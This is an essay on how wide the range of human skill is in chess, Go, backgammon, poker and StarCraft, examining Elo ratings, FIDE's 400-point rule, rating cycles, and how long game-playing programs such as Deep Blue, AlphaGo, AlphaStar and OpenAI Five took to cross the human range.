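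Longer contests widen the spread of ratings. Duersch and colleagues calculate that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent needs 105 tournaments to have a 75% chance of being ahead. If those 105 tournaments counted as one match, the better player's lead would be about 190 points, slightly more than the standard deviation in chess. A player who is one standard deviation better needs three games to reach 75% in chess and one in Go.

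Backgammon players ran into this problem early and built match length into their ratings. Their usual formula multiplies the rating lead by the square root of the match length in points. A 100-point rating lead gives a 53% chance of winning a one-point match and a 64% chance of winning a 25-point match, which is the same as a 100-point lead gives in chess.

### Is there a natural length?

Robertie's solution was to compare contests that take about the same amount of time. He treated a tournament chess game as equivalent to a 25-point backgammon match because both last four or five hours. For Scrabble he suggested a best-of-five series, and for poker a two-player contest of similar duration. This explains why poker has a depth of 8 in his table and 1 in the 2015 paper. A reader of Regan's post applied the time rule to tennis, using data on players from high school to professional level, and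 estimated that tennis was about as deep as Go.

Comparing games over equal time corrects for repetition but not for added chance. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes "deca-chess", in which the winner is whoever wins more of ten chess games, and "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin either picks the winner or calls for a normal game. Both require the same knowledge as chess, yet by the usual definition deca-chess is deeper and coin-chess is shallower. Dividing by time corrects deca-chess, which takes ten times as long, but not coin-chess. In a similar example from Regan, a coin decides half of all games, as in 50%-chess. Nobody can have an expected score above 0.75, so a line of players who each score 75% against the next can never be more than one step long.

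The LessWrong post suggests measuring a game's depth in units of effort. One unit is how much better a typical person plays when trying hard than when playing half-heartedly, and the depth is the number of units between the worst and the best player. Chess, deca-chess and coin-chess would then be equally deep, provided there were enough rounds to average out the luck. The idea is appealing, but rating lists don't record how hard players were trying.

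For now the most defensible comparisons are between games that take a similar amount of time, involve little chance and have player pools that include beginners. Chess and Go come closest to this. Every method here finds that Go is wider, but how much wider is less certain. The ratio of Go's width to chess's is about 1.5 when comparing Elo-type points from the European Go formula with chess ratings from 600 to 2800. It is 1.6 in the Heidelberg data, 2.3 by Mérő's count and 2.9 by Robertie's. Any forecast that relies on the size of the ratio has to allow for values from about 1.5 to 2.9.

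Backgammon's skill range is about a seventh as wide as that of chess by the Heidelberg measure and ten elevenths as wide by Mérő's. Both figures could be right for their own match lengths, so a width for backgammon or poker means little without a stated length of play.

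## How far can the ratings be trusted as a measure of human ability?

Ratings cover only people who play. FIDE's list has about 560,000 names, or roughly one person in 15,000. Leaving out non-players mostly affects the estimate of where the median person stands. The largest rating gaps are also the least tested, because beginners almost never play champions. The number of points between them comes from adding up many small gaps between players closer in skill.

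### Where would the median adult stand?

Nobody seems to have rated a random sample of adults at chess, so the median adult's level has to be estimated. The closest thing to a record of ordinary beginners is the German federation's database of about 131,000 players, which uses a scale close to Elo's. According to the model in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, boys in the database are rated about 700 at age 10 and girls about 650, and both reach about 1300 at around 20. But these children joined a club and entered tournaments. An adult who knows how the pieces move but has never studied the game is probably weaker than the adult beginner rated 600 in the Buffalo notes.

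Casual players open large numbers of new accounts on chess sites, which should make these accounts more useful. But every Lichess newcomer starts at 1500, so a new account's rating means little until results have moved it. Someone who loses five games and never returns also soon drops out of the weekly charts.

In a LessWrong discussion of Carlsen and the median human, one participant proposed a rating of 0 for a program that picks its moves at random, which marks the bottom of the scale, and 1000 for the median player. A rating of 1000 looks too high for the median adult, because the German children, who are keen enough to play tournaments, pass it only some time between the ages of 10 and 20. But someone who has just learned the rules should easily beat the random program by taking the pieces it leaves undefended. A rating between 300 and 600 seems reasonable for the median adult.

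That would put the median adult 2,200 to 2,500 points below Carlsen's 2804, about twice the gap for the median player on FIDE's list. Carlsen would be four to eight times as far above the median adult as the median adult is above a random mover, close to the low end of the LessWrong claim of 10 to 1,000 times. Extending FIDE's 2024 correction below 1000, as above for adult beginners, would shrink Carlsen's lead over the median adult to between 1,650 and 1,800 points.

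### More players, better champions

The top of the range also depends on how many people play, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, found that the expected best performance in a group rises roughly with the logarithm of its size, by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. The gain slowly shrinks as the group grows, so 0.7 is too high for very large groups.

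Charness and Gerchak used the rule to explain why some countries, and men, dominate chess, and the differences it predicted were very close to the real ones. Bilalić and colleagues (2009), in *Why are the best women so good at chess?*, tested it on the German database, which then had over 120,000 players, 113,000 of them men, according to National Geographic's *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?* If men and women had the same average rating and the same spread, the 100 best of 113,000 men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the 100 best of 7,000 women about 2.5. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the difference in the number of players accounts for 96% of the real gap between the top 100 men and the top 100 women.

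The weak point is the assumption that male and female players differ only in number. Michael Knapp recalculated the German figures in 2010 and found that the larger number of male players explains only about two thirds of the gap. Chabris and Glickman (2006), in *Sex Differences in Intellectual Performance*, studied more than 250,000 tournament players over 13 years and found that men had higher average ratings than women, but that their ratings did not vary more. Boys and girls who started at the same level improved and dropped out at equal rates, but more boys entered, and with higher first ratings. In places where at least half of the new young players were girls, the girls' first ratings were no lower than the boys'.

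Howard doubts that the gap between men and women comes mainly from fewer women playing. The 50 best men have stayed about 250 points ahead of the 50 best women since 1975. In Georgia, where women make up about 25% of players against 11% on FIDE's whole list, the gap is only a little smaller. By the 0.7 rule, the higher share should have roughly halved the part of the gap that comes from numbers, from 0.64 standard deviations to 0.33. Howard suspects a difference in natural talent, but the Georgian figures can't separate talent from coaching, encouragement or the age at which children start.

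The rule also gives an estimate, probably far too high, of how much the top rating would rise if everyone alive played as seriously as the people on FIDE's list. There would be about 15,000 times as many players, and on a bell curve the best of 8 billion should be about 1.7 standard deviations above the best of 560,000. FIDE's list has a standard deviation of about 280 points, judging by the distance from its median to its 90th percentile, so the best human would be rated about 470 points higher than today. One reason to doubt this figure is that the same bell curve puts the best player on the present list at about 3030, more than 200 points above Carlsen. Another is that people with a gift for chess are more likely than others to have taken it up already.

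The highest rating has risen slowly. Fischer reached 2785 in 1972, Kasparov 2851 in 1999 and Carlsen 2882 in 2014, while FIDE's list grew about a thousandfold. Most of that growth came from players the old minimum rating had excluded, and listing weak players who were already playing does not make an exceptional champion more likely.

### What would training change?

The range of skill among people as they are reflects differences in both ability and years of practice. Yudkowsky's argument from brain anatomy is about what people are capable of, so the relevant range is the one that would remain if everyone trained hard.

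A participant in a forum discussion of AI progress guessed that the range of Go skill among people who have practised is quite narrow. They thought the median person could reach a few amateur dan with practice, which would leave about ten stones between an unusually bad player and the best human. A beginner at 30 kyu is about 39 stones below the best professional, so training would remove three quarters of the range in stones. It would remove less than half of the range in winning odds, because the 29 stones it removes are at the bottom of the scale, where a stone changes the odds least. By the European formula, the remaining ten stones, from 1 kyu to the best professional, are worth about 1,780 Elo-type points, against 3,210 for the full range.

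The guess isn't based on data, but chess has records of what players gain from practice. Howard averaged the ratings of 223 future grandmasters who entered FIDE's list at age 12 or younger and went on to play at least 1,200 rated games. Their average rating rose quickly at first, then more slowly, then levelled off. International Masters and Woman Grandmasters who had played as many games without earning a higher title followed the same pattern, but levelled off lower. The Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin played 5,316 rated games, more than anyone else since FIDE began publishing game counts in 1985. His rating reached a plateau, fluctuated there for years and then declined.

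If skill depended only on the number of games played, these groups would have ended up at the same level. Howard also ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden causes behind many measurements, and concluded that becoming a grandmaster takes a lot of natural talent, while reaching International Master may take much less. Both results are limited because Howard chose the 223 players for their success, so their curve shows how grandmasters improve rather than what an average child would gain from 1,200 games. Counting rated games also leaves out private study and coaching, which may differ a great deal between two players with the same number of games.

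The German curve has a similar problem. Part of the rise from 700 to 1300 between the ages of 10 and 20 probably comes from weaker players giving up, which raises the average rating even if nobody improves.

The best-known case is the Polgár sisters, three Hungarian girls who were trained by their father from early childhood and all became very strong players. Some people take their success as proof that practice matters more than talent. Howard thinks a closer look at the case shows the importance of talent. Because the sisters shared both genes and training, their success can't settle which mattered more.

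FIDE's list may be the best available substitute for a trained population, since most people on it have played seriously for at least a few years. Its median is about 1,090 points below Carlsen. If everyone trained as much as these players have, the median would probably be lower than theirs, because people with little aptitude tend not to take up tournament chess. If everyone trained as hard as a professional, the median could be much higher. Howard's tentative remark about International Masters, if stretched a long way, would even allow for a median not far below 2400, only about 400 points from the top. The present ratings therefore do little to constrain estimates of the trained range.

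### Do favourites score as predicted?

Elo's formula assumes that rating gaps add up, even between players who never meet. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that ratings can go wrong even when the players have a clear order. Suppose Anna beats both Ben and Chloe 55% of the time, and Ben beats Chloe 95% of the time. Anna is the best of the three because she is the favourite against both of the others. But if each plays the others once, Anna scores 1.10 points on average, while Ben scores 0.45 against Anna and 0.95 against Chloe, or 1.40 in total. Elo's method therefore rates Ben above Anna and makes him the favourite against her.

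One proposal is to give each player a second number, for consistency, alongside the usual one for strength. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, Ben's consistency is high and Anna's is low.

Whether this matters for real rating lists depends on how favourites do in lopsided games, which are rare. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives results for 434,000 FIDE games in which the two players' ratings averaged about 2000. The players were about 400 points apart in only 2.6% of these games. Gaps of 1,000 points are far rarer.

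Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared predictions with results in 1.54 million FIDE games from October 2007 to August 2010. The favourites scored less than predicted throughout the middle of the curve. Players who led by 240 points should have scored 80% and scored 76%, which fits a lead of 200. The ratio was nearly the same everywhere, so a listed gap of 600 points stood for a real one of about 500. When Sonas multiplied every gap by 5/6, the S-shaped curve fitted the results very well, including those at large gaps. (This was before the stretching of the list became much worse.)

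Sonas also took back his 2002 proposal to replace the curve with a straight line. The 2007–2010 data still show a straight line for games in which both players are rated 2200 or higher, but those games are less than a fifth of the total. He now thinks that strong players cannot be treated as a separate pool, because nearly all of them came up through the lower ratings. Studying only masters would therefore give the wrong shape for the whole curve.

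Milvang had far more data, 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023. Before fitting a model, Milvang compressed the ratings below 2000, much as FIDE did in 2024, and increased the compression each month to keep up with the drift. On the corrected scale, favourites scored almost what the formula predicts. This agreement supports the shape of the curve, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the correction, because Milvang chose the compression to make the ratings representative.

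There is little evidence on how champions score against ordinary club players. Sonas, quoted in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), counted only 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000 in the 15 months to April 2023. The stronger players scored 192 points out of a possible 199.

| Source | Rating lead | Score predicted by the formula | Actual score |
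|---|---|---|---|
| Sonas, 2007–2010 | 240 | 80% | 76% |
| Sonas, 2007–2010 | 400 | 91% | 88% |
| Sonas, 2007–2010 | 700 | 98% | 98% (53 games) |
| Milvang, corrected ratings | 200 | 76% | 74% |
| Milvang, corrected ratings | 400 | 91% | 90% |
| Friedel, 2022–2023 | over 600 | over 97% | 96.5% |

The 96.5% in the last row corresponds to a lead of about 580 points, but the listed gaps were all larger than 600. Part of the difference comes from the underrated players below 2000, whose ratings FIDE had not yet corrected.

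Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, also found that underdogs do better than the formula predicts, using 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher. Playing White is worth about 35 points, but this effect cancels the whole advantage when the favourite has White against an opponent rated 417 points lower. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, by contrast, the stronger program did better than predicted. A program rated 3400 with White against one rated 3200 performed as though it had another 119 points. A 200-point gap between two programs is therefore not quite equivalent to a 200-point gap between two people, even when both scales use the same formula.

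Direct games can't confirm very large rating gaps. Sonas found that players who led by 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%, and he suspected that nobody should expect more than 99%, however large the lead. If even the best player loses one game in a hundred to illness, oversleeping or a blundered queen, the results will never show a lead of more than about 800 rating points.

Regan's 2,200-point chain from beginner to champion is a usable estimate of the human range in chess, give or take several hundred points, but the odds it implies, 320,000 to 1, are not a reliable forecast of what would happen if the two played. If Sonas's ratio of 5/6 held along the whole chain, the chain would shrink by a sixth, to 1,830 points, but the odds would fall more than eightfold, to about 38,000 to 1.

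### FIDE's 400-point rule

For most players, FIDE counts any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. Under this cap, a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 gains at least 0.8 points for beating an amateur, however weak. The limit was 350 points until about 2010.

The rule protects strong players who enter open tournaments, where they often meet much weaker opponents and cannot gain much by winning. But it also lets them gain rating points by seeking out such opponents. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, won 11 games against players rated as low as 1800 in two American state events. He gained nine points, close to the 8.8 (11 × 0.8) that the rule allows. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that at least five other players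 of that level had regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024 and 2025.

After restoring the rule in full in March 2024, FIDE narrowed it for top players in two steps:

- Since December 2024, under FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024), rapid and blitz games between players 600 or more points apart do not count if either player is rated above 2600.
- Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap in slow games for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people.

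Sonas calculated how the last change affects a typical grandmaster who plays 13 games against opponents below 2000 and scores 12.5 points. Under the old rule the expected score is about 12, so the grandmaster gains 5 points. Under the new rule FIDE's table rounds the expected score up to 100%, or 13 points, so the grandmaster loses 5 points for the same result. A player rated 2649 still gains points from that result, but one rated 2650 now loses them. Sonas would have preferred a 500-point or 600-point rule, which would set the expected score at 96% or 98% and match real results better. The grandmaster David Howell called the change short-sighted and thought players seeking out weak opponents had never been a big problem.

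A few points at the very top hardly affect the human range. A reader of Sonas's 2011 article raised a more serious possibility, that the 400-point rule had caused the stretching Sonas found. Under the rule, favourites who score more than 92% against much weaker opponents gain points they shouldn't, and the top of the list drifts away from the bottom. The rule probably explains only part of the stretching. By Sonas's figures, favourites reached 92% only at a lead of about 500 points. Between 400 and 500 they scored below 92% and lost points, and more games fall in that band than above it.

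### Cycles

Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The theory that LessWrong readers raised against Yudkowsky's chess story comes from Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They argue that people enjoy games which reward practice and allow different styles of play. They picture such a game as a spinning top, whose height represents the skill gained through practice and whose width represents the variety of styles that beat each other in cycles. The top narrows towards the peak because few strategies are good enough to compete there, and towards the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

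To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues collected strategies for a game and recorded how each did against every other. They then found the Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of strategies that no other strategy in the collection beats on average. The strategies in that mixture form the first cluster. They removed these and repeated the calculation to get the second cluster, continuing until no strategies were left. The order of the clusters measures skill, and their size measures cycling. In rock-paper-scissors all three strategies end up in one cluster, while in a game that follows Elo's formula exactly every cluster has a single member.

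Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most games they used about 1,000 versions of standard game-playing programs that searched to different depths, including some that tried to lose. In all nine, the clusters were largest in the middle of the skill range. In Blotto, which theorists study but few people play for fun, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. They also proved that Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 players long, though only with contrived, very weak players like those in Cauwet and colleagues' proof.

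These strategies were all programs, and people might play differently. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) therefore used over a billion records of human games from Lichess and an older chess server. It found the same shape, with the most cycling at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and less towards both ends. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

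Cycles, in which player A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, are most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is also where Lichess has the most players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck in this range because learning to beat one style of opponent doesn't help them against another. The overlap may have a simpler explanation, since the starting rating of 1500 would put many players in that range even if chess had no cycles.

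Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can arise by chance. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) finds them in 12.4% of groups of three players in men's professional tennis and 13.9% in women's, but it includes pairs with as few as one earlier match. If every match were a coin flip, a quarter of such groups would form cycles, so many of those in the tennis data probably come from chance results between well-matched players.

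A better test is whether a model that allows cycles predicts new results more accurately than ordinary ratings do. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), ordinary ratings picked the winner of professional tennis matches 65.8% of the time and the more flexible model 65.2%, so allowing for cycles did not improve the predictions. In StarCraft II, the flexible model was right 76.6% of the time, against 71.3% for ordinary ratings. Its estimates broke a rule called stochastic transitivity in 70% of all groups of three players. Under this rule, if Chloe usually beats Ben, Anna should be less likely to beat Chloe than to beat Ben. Three players can break the rule without forming a cycle, since Anna may still be the favourite against both.

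StarCraft players choose among armies with different strengths, and an army can be good against one opponent's favourite units and bad against another's. Chess players have less room for such mismatches. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. Results between chess players who had met more than 80 times fitted a single order of strength. StarCraft results fitted one less well, even between players who had met more than 200 times.

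Cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, hardly matter when comparing a beginner with a champion. They make it harder to rank players precisely in the middle of the skill range, where cycles are most common. A StarCraft player's rating there depends more on which opponents the player happened to meet than a chess player's does.

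## When did programs enter the human range in each game, and when did they leave it?

Programs entered the human range in chess in 1957 and left it in 2006. In draughts they entered it in about 1956 and left in 1994, and in Go they entered it before 1987 and left in 2017. In StarCraft II the best-known program did not reach the level of the best players. The entry dates are less certain than the exit dates, because early programs seldom played people with ratings. The exit dates depend on whether one counts a match win against the champion or requires a higher rating.

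| Game | Program at beginner level | Program level with or above the best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 (or 1997) | 49 (or 40) |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Backgammon | no good record | about 1992 | unknown |
| Poker (two players) | no good record | 2017 | unknown |
| StarCraft | about 1998 | strong professional level only, 2018 | about 21 so far |
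| Dota 2 | no good record | 2019, under restricted rules | at most 6 |

### Chess

AI Impacts dates the start of the chess crossing from a chart in *Robot*, a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957. Moravec gave no source. The machine is probably the Bernstein program, apparently the first that could play a complete game. If so, computers played like human beginners as soon as they could play at all. A chart by L. Stephen Coles, also without sources, shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, but that is seven years before the Bernstein program, so Moravec's date is more plausible. The 800 rating can only be a rough estimate, but at the pace programs later improved, an error of 200 points would move the entry date by only about five years.

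The date when chess programs left the human range is better documented. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's record FIDE rating of 2851 and Carlsen's later peak. That list rates only computers, so its ratings are not directly comparable with FIDE's. If its scale ran 100 points above FIDE's, programs would have needed another year or two to pass the human record.

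Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov gives an earlier date for chess programs leaving the human range. Kasparov was rated 2795 that year, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, and lost by 2½ points to 3½. That score corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points for Deep Blue. The margin of error over six games is more than 100 points in either direction, so Kasparov may still have been the stronger player. Programs probably left the human range between 1997 and 2006.

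Chess programs passed the average player long before they passed the champion. A straight line from a rating of 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 rises by about 43 points a year. On that line, programs passed the median US member of today (838) in 1958, the rule-of-thumb average of 1500 in 1973, and the median active FIDE player (about 1600) in 1976. These years may be slightly too early, because estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s commonly range from 800 to 1200, whereas the line is already above 1300 by 1970. Even so, programs spent roughly a third of the period below the average player and two thirds between the average player and the champion. If the median adult would rate 300 to 600, as estimated earlier, the first complete program was already better than most people.

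### Go

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Nobody seems to know how well it played. Grace estimates that programs passed beginner level before 1987, based on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the early data are poor, since programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Programs could have entered the human range in any year from 1968 to 1987, so they took between 30 and 49 years to cross it. The longest of these estimates equals the time the crossing took in chess.

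If programs had improved at a steady rate from beginner level in 1987 to the level of the best professional in 2017, a gap of 39 stones, they would have reached 5 kyu, the median on the KGS server, in about 2006. This is little more than a guess because the starting date is so vague.

It is clearer when Go programs left the human range than when they entered it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace also compares versions of the program. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. If Ke Jie had been as strong as AlphaGo Zero, he should have beaten the May version about nine times out of ten, but he lost all three games.

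The argument depends on a program's lead over another program carrying over to human opponents. Bertrand and colleagues' examples show that a lead does not always carry over, but the margin here is wide.

### Draughts, backgammon and poker

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in July 1951. In February 1956 Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a much better one on television. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives 1956 as the likely date that a program entered the human range, and 1961 as the latest possible date. Its evidence includes an account that Samuel's program easily beat novices and a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after the company showed the program to shareholders. AI Impacts took most of its dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies there, and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

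In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. Nealey didn't win that title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever held it. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, this exaggeration led people to think that computers had solved draughts, so researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for over 25 years. Much of the 38 years that programs took to cross the human range therefore reflects neglect rather than the difficulty of the game.

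In 1994 the checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. The draws showed that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better. Tinsley was far ahead of every other human, so Chinook had probably passed the rest of them some years before. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and built that play into Chinook. After that, no human could win a game against it (Grayson 2007, *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*). Chinook also took less than a second to overturn a verdict on one position that masters had accepted for 97 years.

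Backgammon and poker have usable dates for when programs left the human range, but no good dates for when they entered it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) dates the backgammon milestone to 1992, the year of TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that improved by playing against itself. TD-Gammon came close to the best players without clearly passing them, so programs probably left the human range a little later. In poker, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017 over 120,000 hands. Poker involves so much luck that a match as short as Deep Blue's would not have shown which side was better. Libratus's successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

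### StarCraft and the dispute over speed

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to cross the human range, from the release of the original game in 1998 to strong professional level in December 2018. The computer opponent that came with the game doesn't count as a fair player, because it could see what its human opponent was doing, which the rules normally hide. The starting date is instead based on Korzekwa's impression, from talking to people who write StarCraft programs, that from the beginning someone could have written a fair program that beat a person who had just learned the game.

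Programs then spent most of two decades in the lower part of the human range. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that no earlier program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although the most successful ones gave tens of thousands of commands a minute or viewed the whole map at once.

DeepMind's own program, AlphaStar, plays StarCraft II, the 2010 sequel, and was developed with help from the game's publisher, Blizzard. The researchers first trained it to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of the ladder. They then had it play against a "league" of its own earlier versions and other programs trained to find its weaknesses. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each. Dario "TLO" Wünsch played an army other than his usual one. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz,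 who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, played his usual army.

Players soon objected that AlphaStar had won by clicking faster and more precisely than any human could. DeepMind had pointed to the average action rates, which in the second game against MaNa were 180 a minute for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recordings and found an important difference that was not visible in the averages. MaNa was busiest early in the game, when he was switching quickly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was busiest in battle, where every action mattered.

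Korzekwa then compared five-second bursts during combat. Professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and none clearly exceeded 450. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one burst of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, but said that separating useful actions from nervous clicking was much harder than expected. AlphaStar could also see the whole map without moving the game's camera. DeepMind trained another version that had to move the camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019, though that version had trained for only half as long.

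DeepMind tightened the rules for the next test. AlphaStar could take at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, had to move the camera, and reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds on top of the pauses between its observations of the game. Blizzard employees and professional players advised on the limits, and Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, approved them. In the summer of 2019 the program played under anonymous accounts on Blizzard's European ladder, against people who had agreed that they might face it. The secrecy broke down at one point when players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games.

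The researchers tested three stages of training:

| Version | Average MMR | Place among about 90,000 ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 3,699 | above 84% |
| After 27 days in the league | not stated | top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | about 6,050 | above 99.8% |

The final version won 61 of its 90 games. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 with Zerg to 6,275 with Protoss, all at Grandmaster level.

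The paper also gives the formula that Blizzard uses to turn a gap in matchmaking rating into a probability of winning, which most publishers keep to themselves:

P = Φ((r1 − r2) / 568)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. In StarCraft, a lead of 400 MMR gives a 76% chance of winning, so it is one class step. The final AlphaStar was about 2,350 MMR above the imitation-only version, or nearly six class steps. By a rough interpolation of FIDE's list, a chess player at the 99.8th percentile is fewer than three class steps above one at the 84th. So the human range in StarCraft II looks wide, at least at the upper end.

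AlphaStar did not reach the top of that range. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said that 50 to 100 players could probably still beat it (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*). Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, put it nowhere near world-champion level in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, and thought it vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. People who played it on the ladder reported mistakes that no strong human makes, such as walling itself into its own base with buildings. DeepMind nonetheless considered the challenge complete, so StarCraft has dates for entering the human range and reaching professional level, but none for leaving the range.

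### Dota 2

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. It was the first program to defeat a world champion team in an esport. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes on its side.

Berner and colleagues describe a restricted game in which teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use the items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules decided the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought most of their equipment. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than a typical person's, which is about 250. It had an advantage similar to the early AlphaStar's, because it received all the visible information at every moment, while a human has to click around the map to find it.

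OpenAI also looked for weaknesses by letting anyone play against the program for four days. It played 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, including some abandoned before play had properly started. Without those games, the program still won 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so some must have won more than once, which suggests that they had found a real weakness.

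There is no good date for when a Dota 2 program first reached beginner level. The game came out in 2013, so programs took at most six years to cross the human range, and they did so in a reduced version of the game.

### Decades for the field, hours for one program

Once researchers have the right method, a single program can cross the human range in far less time than the whole field took. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after three days of training it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, Go and shogi, with no knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how long AlphaZero took to pass the strongest existing programs.

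| Game | The field | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years from beginner to above the best human | 4 hours from random moves to above Stockfish, a computer champion |
| Go | more than 30 years | 8 hours from random moves to above the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| StarCraft | about 21 years from beginner to strong professional | 44 days from the 84th percentile to above the 99.8th |
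| Dota 2 | at most 6 years | 180 days, spread over ten months, from random play to beating the world champions |

In shogi, where programs had only recently beaten human champions, AlphaZero passed the best program in under two hours.

AlphaZero spent only part of its four hours of chess training in the human range, since it began weaker than any beginner and ended stronger than a program that was already far better than Carlsen. The training also took more computing than four hours suggests. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games, which comes to about 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The chips, the neural networks and the idea of learning through self-play all came out of the decades in the middle column.

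The StarCraft figure depends on human players in another way. In a simplified test, a version of AlphaStar trained without any human games was about 1,400 Elo points weaker than the full version. The full version's 44 days of training therefore started from a level it had learned from human games.

Someone who wants to know how much warning AI progress will give needs both kinds of time. Chess enthusiasts could watch programs improve for half a century, but AlphaStar's progress was much harder to follow from outside. On 3 November 2018, Vinyals said at a Blizzard event that it was still a bit early to let the program play against people. On 12 December it beat its first professional opponent 5–0, and the public heard about it six weeks later. OpenAI Five's training could have been shorter. When OpenAI repeated it with the finished design, it used two months and a fifth of the computation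 to train a program that won 98% of its games against the one that had beaten the world champions.

### How far ahead the best chess programs are

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they left the human range. On the Swedish list, the best program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year while programs were climbing through the human range. The 2020 rating is 754 points above Carlsen's present one, a gap that predicts he would score a little over one point in a hundred games. But the two ratings come from different pools, and games between people and top programs on equal terms are too rare and too one-sided to check the prediction.

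Handicap games give a better check, because they can be close. The program starts without one of its pieces, and the handicap that makes the contest even measures its lead. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the upper hand when programs first beat them, and that the figure has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. Alexander reckons one pawn is roughly the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If that difference is about 300 rating points, 2.4 pawns are worth some 720 points, close to the 754 from the Swedish list. Both figures are rough, and the agreement may be partly luck.

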